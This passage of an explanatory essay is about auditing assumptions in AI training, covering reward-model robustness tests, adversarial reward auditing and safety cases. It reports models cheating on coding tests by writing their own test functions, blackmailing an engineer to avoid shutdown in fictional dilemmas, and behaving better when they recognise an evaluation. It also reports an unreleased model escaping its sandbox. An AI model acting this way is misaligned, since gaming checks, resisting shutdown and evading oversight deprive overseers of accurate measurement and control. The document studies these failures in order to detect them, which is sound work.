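Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when such habits spread. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, each time with a single system prompt, and then tested the models with other prompts. Some of the training prompts described a specific persona, including one that was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

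| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a persona prompt alone hardly changed behavior under other prompts. After earlier training with no system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate of the habit under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt, so a habit spreads when training changes that default rather than only a distant persona. Across 120 fine-tuned models with four different habits, the habit tended to spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in a state closer to its default. The average correlations were 0.72 and 0.59 for the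 two models tested.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account. ChatGPT's models go through many stages of training, and the Nerdy reward worked through reinforcement learning, whereas these models learned from examples.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment in which a model could cheat on coding problems by supplying its own test function. During training, the prompt described the model as an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. The reward applied under the first prompt had changed the model's behavior even under a prompt that forbade cheating.

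They reduced the spread with a version of the drift penalty that applies to the model's answers when it has no system prompt. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. An ordinary drift penalty also stopped the cheating, but the model lost most of those gains. OpenAI could try the same approach with personality rewards, although nobody has shown that it works on a model as large as ChatGPT's.

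### When good behavior doesn't spread

Training often has the opposite problem of changing a model too little. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and using more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

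But training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce misbehavior in Anthropic's broader audits. Another set of conversations, in which the user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice, was much less like the test. Training on these conversations matched the larger set's test result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best in the audits.

Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also cut the rate of blackmail in the dilemmas from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail.

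Kutasov and colleagues suspect that examples work better when they teach the reasons for good behavior, but say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Lindsey, a colleague at Anthropic, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character may change its behavior in only a narrow range of situations.

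The same training can also have different effects on different models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, but they adopted different values because they had first trained on different documents. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding good traits such as truthfulness had improved behavior well beyond those traits. The result was the same with one open model but much weaker with others.

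A developer therefore can't assume either that a reward's effects will stay in one setting or that they will spread. The only safe course is to measure the behavior both where the reward applies and where it doesn't. Mentions of goblins were easy to count once someone thought to do it. A safety failure is harder to find when training has removed it only from test-like situations, because the model then scores well on the test.

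### Grade

The assumption that users' approval tracks their benefit is false for quick reactions such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Users in the A/B test seemed to like a model that OpenAI withdrew within days because it encouraged harmful behavior. The assumption is false whether or not the reward based on these ratings caused the model's sycophancy.

OpenAI suspects that the combination of changes caused the problem, but it hadn't measured whether each change was safe in the respect that mattered. The assumption that individually safe changes are also safe together is therefore untested.

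The assumption that the release tests would show a problem was false. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled the testers who sensed that something was wrong.

The evidence also refutes the assumption that a reward applied in one setting affects only that setting. OpenAI's evidence comes from the company itself, but Zhao and colleagues found that a reward's effects spread in the same way in an open model, which then cheated even under a prompt that forbade it. Anthropic's broader audits found no improvement from training on test-like cases, which contradicts the opposite assumption, that good behavior learned on such cases will carry over to other situations.

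## Auditing assumptions before and after deployment

OpenAI started from the tests it already had when it checked its April 2025 update, and none of the four kinds of checks it ran measured sycophancy. An auditor instead picks an assumption and looks for a measurement that could show it is false.

### The steps of an audit

1. State the assumption so that it could fail. "Our labels reflect what users want" is too vague. "Tenants who ask about deposits prefer the answer our labelers chose in at least 70% of pairs" could turn out to be false.
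2. Choose a measurement that doesn't share the assumption. OpenAI's A/B test failed this requirement, because it counted the same kind of clicks as the new reward.
3. Fix the threshold and the response before anyone sees the data.
4. Test the complete system before release, with prompts and people like those it will meet.
5. Repeat the test in use, on a schedule and after every change to the model, the training data or the audience.
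6. Record the result, however dull, with the date, the model version, the threshold and the name of the person responsible.

Deciding in advance what result would trigger a response, and what that response would be, is probably the easiest step for developers to skip. If OpenAI had written a rule such as "we delay if a third of the testers object" a month before its April 2025 launch, it would not have had to weigh its testers' unease against good metrics at the last minute.

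Useful measurements already exist for several assumptions. Loops of comparisons, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, can reveal preferences that don't fit a single score, and repeated questions can reveal careless labelers. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing outputs for the same task. For reward models, researchers have built a general method with proper statistics.

### How Reward Auditor works

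Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Auditor* that accuracy on a clean test set can hide weaknesses that appear only when a prompt contains typos or an answer comes in an unfamiliar format. They test the assumption that such changes, which shouldn't matter, don't make the reward model less sure which answer is better.

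The measure is the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer, the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. If the reward model scores the preferred Answer A at 2 and Answer B at 1, its confidence in A is 73%. If adding an irrelevant web link to the end of the tenant's question changes the scores to 1.8 and 1.2, confidence falls to 65%. Accuracy doesn't change, because A still scores higher.

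The auditor repeats this for $N$ pairs and records the drop in confidence $d_i$ for each. Comparing every pair with its own altered version removes the effect of some pairs being harder than others. Two numbers summarize the drops:

$$\hat e=\frac{\mathrm{mean}(d)}{\mathrm{std}(d)},\qquad \hat t=\hat e\,\sqrt{N}$$

The effect size $\hat e$ measures the average drop relative to how much the drops vary. The statistic $\hat t$ also accounts for the number of pairs, because the same average drop is more convincing in 1,000 pairs than in 10.

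To find out whether chance could explain the result, the program reverses the sign of each $d_i$ at random and recalculates $\hat t$. If the web link made no systematic difference, a drop of 8 points would be as likely as a rise of 8 points, so the reversed data should look much like the real data. The program does this $B$ times and counts the number of times $c$ that the result is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

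$$\hat p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}$$

which estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a result. Adding 1 to both numbers makes the estimate slightly cautious. With ten pairs that all show a drop, only one of the 1,024 possible patterns of signs does as well as the real data, so the p-value is about 0.001.

Zang and colleagues use ten different alterations, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If a reward model had no weaknesses and each of ten independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 40%. They therefore use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags.

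Suppose the ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030 and five that are above 0.2. Considered individually, five fall below 0.05. The standard procedure finds the largest $k$ such that at least $k$ of the p-values are no higher than $0.05\times k/10$. Here $k$ is 4, because four values are at or below 0.020, while $k=5$ would require five values at or below 0.025 and there are only four. The procedure flags those four but not the fifth. The version in *Reward Auditor* also separates alterations that affect the prompt from those that affect the answers, and applies a more lenient limit to a group in which real effects seem common.

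A reward model fails only if the p-value is low enough and the effect size exceeds a margin the auditor chooses. Both conditions are needed because even a trivial drop in confidence becomes statistically significant with enough pairs, and a large drop may be due to chance when there are few.

### What it found

Zang and colleagues audited 26 popular reward models. On chat prompts, the alterations lowered confidence significantly in this many of them:

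| Alteration | What it changes | Models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Answers | 22 |
| Synonyms for key words | Answers | 20 |
| Irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Irrelevant username | Prompt | 12 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Translation, with more detail and structure | Answers | 11 |
| Structured formatting | Answers | 9 |
| More detail | Answers | 4 |
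| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed under both kinds of alteration, but their detailed results show significant drops under both kinds for only 15. Twenty-two models had at least one significant drop. Larger models did not always do better. The four models without any significant drop had between 13 and 34 billion parameters, while two with 70 billion or more failed.

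The synonym result is the most worrying. A landlord's "deductions" and "charges" mean much the same to a tenant, so a reward model that becomes less sure when one word replaces the other is probably relying on particular words. The translation result is harder to interpret, because a tenant who asked in English and received two answers in a language she couldn't read might also have little preference between them.

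Reward models were much more robust on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. A developer who audited a reward model only on mathematics and code, because they are easy to check, would overestimate how reliably it judges, for example, advice to tenants.

Unlike most audits, this one comes with evidence that failing it matters. Zang and colleagues picked five reward models that had done well on chat prompts and five that had done badly. They used each reward model to train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one in ordinary conditions and the other with altered prompts and answers. GPT-5 then compared the two copies' answers, with instructions to ignore style. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the less often the copy trained in altered conditions won. The rank correlation was −0.88, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites.

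That figure is probably too high for reward models in general, because choosing five from each end leaves out the middling ones, which are hardest to rank. The test also covered only ten models, and the judge was itself an AI model. The margin is even weaker as an audit, because Zang and colleagues calculated it from the results of the same ten models. A developer who did that before a release would be basing the pass mark on the results it was meant to judge.

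### Searching for flaws on purpose

Testing a list of ten alterations can only reveal weaknesses that somebody thought of, and nobody at OpenAI would have thought to check for goblins. Adversarial auditing addresses this limitation by training a model to look for weaknesses.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. A language model called the Hacker is rewarded for answers that the reward model overrates, and a smaller model called the Auditor learns to tell these answers from good ones. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activity instead of its final score, because a good answer and an exploit may receive similar scores. The Hacker also gets more reward for answers that the Auditor fails to catch, so each model has to adapt as the other improves.

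In a test with 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average confidence that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, was better than the reward model at telling the groups apart but worse than the Auditor.

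The trained Auditor can then take part in ordinary RLHF, where it cuts the reward of suspicious answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| New coding tasks solved at the first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

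The Auditor's skill carried over well between sycophancy and excessive length, but poorly between either of these and cheating on code. A developer can't assume that an Auditor trained on known problems will catch an unrelated one.

The method can also miss a kind of fault that matters for the earlier cases. Beigi and colleagues look for answers that exploit the reward model, and they acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy. If labelers prefer confident legal advice to correct legal advice, the reward model has learned the labels faithfully and there may be nothing for the Auditor to find. The method adds cost and requires access to the reward model's internals.

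A developer who uses the Auditor in training also loses it as an independent check. The policy's reward depends on the Auditor's output, so answers that fool the Auditor become more common. Beigi and colleagues expect few of these, because the Auditor was already trained against a model that learned to fool it. They may be right, but it would be safer to train a second Auditor on different data and use it only for testing.

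### Indicators for a system in use

Makers of self-driving cars can't test their cars on every road before release. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires them to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. After release, they must keep checking the argument against data from the road.

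Safety performance indicators help catch assumptions that turn out to be less true on the road than they seemed before deployment. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measurement, a threshold, and the claim in the safety case that fails if the measurement crosses the threshold. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an indicator by itself, because that rate may be acceptable if other sensors detect the objects the camera misses. A smooth ride is good for business, but it isn't an indicator unless the safety case depends on it.

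Some indicators, such as collisions, measure harm that has already happened. Others, such as how often one sensor fails to detect a pedestrian, give warning of harm. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that the standard doesn't allow manufacturers to rely on the first kind alone. It also recommends comparing the warnings with the harm that follows, so that engineers can adjust indicators that predict it poorly.

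A chatbot developer could use the same scheme. The thresholds in this table are invented:

| Assumption | Indicator | Alarm | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher reward means a better answer | How often people prefer the released policy to a copy from earlier in training | Below 50% | Return to the earlier copy |
| Labelers do their own work | How often a labeler agrees with a chatbot on pairs where experts say the chatbot is wrong | Above 50% | Review all of that labeler's work |
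| Preferences stay the same | How often people change their answer when they repeat a comparison | 3 points and 2 standard errors above the starting level | Collect new labels |
| Passing the check means the task is done | Share of passing solutions that an engineer rejects | Above 5% | Repair the tests before training on them again |
| A reward affects only its own setting | Rate of the rewarded habit in every other setting | Double the starting rate | Remove the reward and search the training data |

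The response should match the risk. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues list options that range from lowering the speed limit to banning the cars from certain areas to grounding the whole fleet. The developer of a chatbot could add a warning to answers about tenancy law, stop answering such questions for one country, or restore the previous model.

One bad event doesn't always mean that a claim has failed. If a safety case allows for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometers, a single incident may fall within that rate, and only the whole fleet's record can show whether incidents are too frequent. The same goes for a chatbot with millions of users, some of whom will get bad advice in any week.

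### An example with repeated comparisons

For example, a developer measures the indicator for stable preferences in January by showing each of 500 users one pair of answers, then the same pair again two weeks later. Fifty users (10%) change their choice. In July, the developer repeats this with 500 other users, and 75 (15%) change their choice.

The standard error shows how much the difference between two such samples typically varies by chance:

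$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{500}+\frac{1}{500}\right)}=\sqrt{0.125\times0.875\times0.004}\approx0.021$$

Here $\bar p$ is the share who changed in the two samples combined, 12.5%. The rise of 5 percentage points is about 2.4 standard errors. If the true share had stayed the same, a rise this large would occur less than 1% of the time. It also exceeds the 3-point limit, so the alarm goes off and the developer collects new labels.

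This indicator would often miss small rises, which can reflect a large change within a small group of users. A rise from 10% to 12% is only about 1 standard error, and the developer would need roughly 2,800 people in each sample to see it as clearly as the rise to 15%. If 4% of users are tenants facing eviction, and the share of them who change their answers jumps from 10% to 60%, the overall figure rises by only 2 points.

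The indicator would also miss a change in preferences that ended before the second sample was taken. Suppose most users preferred short answers in January, came to prefer long ones in the spring, and had settled on that preference by July. Each group would be consistent over its own two weeks, so the indicator would be 10% in both samples, even though the January labels were out of date. To catch this, the developer has to use the same pairs in both months and compare which answers people choose, as well as how often they change their minds.

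An alarm doesn't identify its cause. People's preferences may become less consistent because their tastes are changing, because newer answers are closer in quality, or because the July users were in a hurry. People can also consistently prefer flattery, which an alarm for inconsistency would miss.

A developer who checks five indicators every month runs 60 tests a year. With a limit of 2 standard errors, chance alone would set off one or two false alarms a year. A correction like Zang and colleagues' would reduce that number, but the developer would miss more real changes. One or two false alarms a year seems acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look.

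### Safety cases for AI models

OpenAI has started to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* announced that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release.

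Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes a plan that would require a company to halt development whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgment without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would end up approving dangerous models.

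This objection is strong against a safety case that claims only that "this model is safe", but weaker against narrower claims. A few thousand comparisons can settle, for example, whether reward still tracks quality at a given distance from the starting policy. A safety case made of such claims wouldn't prove that the whole system is safe, since the list may be incomplete, but others could test each claim and show publicly if it was false. Readers may still mistake a long list of passed tests for the proof of safety that Westover says nobody can give.

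### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to consider "the formulation of assumptions" when managing training and test data, especially about what the data should measure and represent. An example from RLHF is the assumption that a labeler's click measures what a user needs.

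The article also requires data to take account of the place and setting where people will use the system, so labels from one country may not be enough for advice on another country's tenancy law. Developers must also look for harmful biases, particularly where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. OpenAI's goblins spread in much this way, though they were hardly the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

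The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires developers to document their main design choices with "the rationale and assumptions made", what they designed the system to optimize for, and why their performance measures are appropriate. They must also include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible, and a plan for monitoring the system after release. These requirements cover much of the six steps, but neither text tells developers to say in advance what result would show an assumption to be false. A company could file the statement "we assume that labels reflect users' preferences" without ever testing it.

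None of these duties apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendment, says that the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of August 2, 2028.

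### Models that recognize a test

Language models may behave more carefully when they detect signs of an evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it when the task mentions neither.

Researchers followed o3 through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests and stayed at zero in capabilities tests. Reasoning about grading and oversight more broadly became more common in both. In one example, the model considered using code against its instructions but decided not to because someone might inspect the conversation.

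Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behavior, so it doesn't always make a model look better. But it can change an audit's results even when the model behaves the same elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it detects no sign of a test and 1% of the time when it does. If it recognizes half of the auditor's tests, the audit finds misbehavior in 5.5% of runs. If a later version recognizes 90% of them, the figure drops to 1.9%, although users would see no improvement.

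Reading a model's reasoning reveals metagaming only if the model writes it down. In one test, where o3 was under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the later training had taught the model to behave well for good reasons or to stop mentioning the grader. In another test, which used an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

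Developers can reduce the problem of models recognizing tests by measuring behavior in real use, where there is no test. Reviewers at OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT turns they sampled, though this figure includes only metagaming that was visible in what the model wrote. The problem is also smaller for audits of reward models, because reward models are trained to agree with labels and nothing in that training rewards looking good to an auditor.

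### What auditors can see

Outsiders can run some of these audits with only a chatbot subscription. They could count how often the chatbot mentions goblins, or ask people to repeat comparisons of its answers. They can't check how far the policy has moved from its starting point, how labelers did their work, or what a reward signal favored in training. Reward Auditor requires access to the reward model's scores, and the adversarial method requires access to both the scores and the reward model's internal activity.

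*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, says that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. It proposes giving them the kind of access employees have to a company's systems, staff and documents. It recommends that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and notes that the heads of leading AI companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments.

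This would help most with unwritten assumptions. An auditor who can talk to the engineers may learn, for example, that they have always trusted a certain reward signal. Several of the Dutch modelers' assumptions about ozone likewise came up only in a workshop. But evaluators who work in the same office as the people they assess may adopt their assumptions, which is a reason to rotate the evaluators.

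### The audit's own assumptions

Every test in this section also relies on simplifying assumptions. Reward Auditor assumes that its alterations leave the better answer clearly better. Its significance test assumes that, if there is no real effect, confidence is equally likely to rise or drop. The calculation with 500 comparisons assumes that the answers are independent. They would not be if 100 people had each judged five pairs and some people wavered much more than others. The rise to 15% might then be only 1.6 standard errors instead of 2.4, which would be too small to trigger the alarm.

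Auditors of AI agents also assume that an agent's actions during a test won't affect anything outside it. In 2026, however, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a test environment meant to be closed off, and the company then paused its most advanced training, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as one of two developments behind the company's concern.

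Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, as a practical alternative to auditing each audit without end. A claim can fail without triggering any of its indicators, so they propose a second layer of indicators that are triggered when harm occurs and none of the ordinary ones gave warning. The sycophancy incident would have triggered this second layer, since people were complaining in public while the release tests looked good. This method detects a gap only after it has done some damage, but it shows the developer that the list of indicators is too short, and it requires no theory about what is missing.

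### Cost

The most practical objection to auditing assumptions is that it costs too much. Many assumptions are best tested by training a second model and having people compare it with the first, and doing this for dozens of assumptions is expensive. Car makers face the same limit. Ratiu and colleagues accept that a safety case is too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim.

Developers can limit the cost of auditing by focusing on the most influential assumptions. Suppose a developer lists 40 assumptions and a proper experiment on each costs $50,000, or $2 million in total. A few days of scoring with the pedigree matrix might show that only eight are both influential and poorly supported, and testing those would cost $400,000. The developer can test the others later or track them with a cheap indicator. It can also check assumptions about things that change quickly, such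 as users' requests, every month and the rest once per release.

The same data can also serve more than one audit. The 500 repeated comparisons measure how much people waver. With a few more questions, they can show whether old labels still match users' choices and whether hired labelers agree with users.

The objection is still partly right, because someone has to estimate each assumption's influence before testing it, and a developer who tests only the assumptions that already seem important will keep missing the same ones. Few people, for example, would have ranked a reward for nerdy jokes near the top. It is therefore worth spending a small part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, on assumptions picked at random from the bottom of the list.
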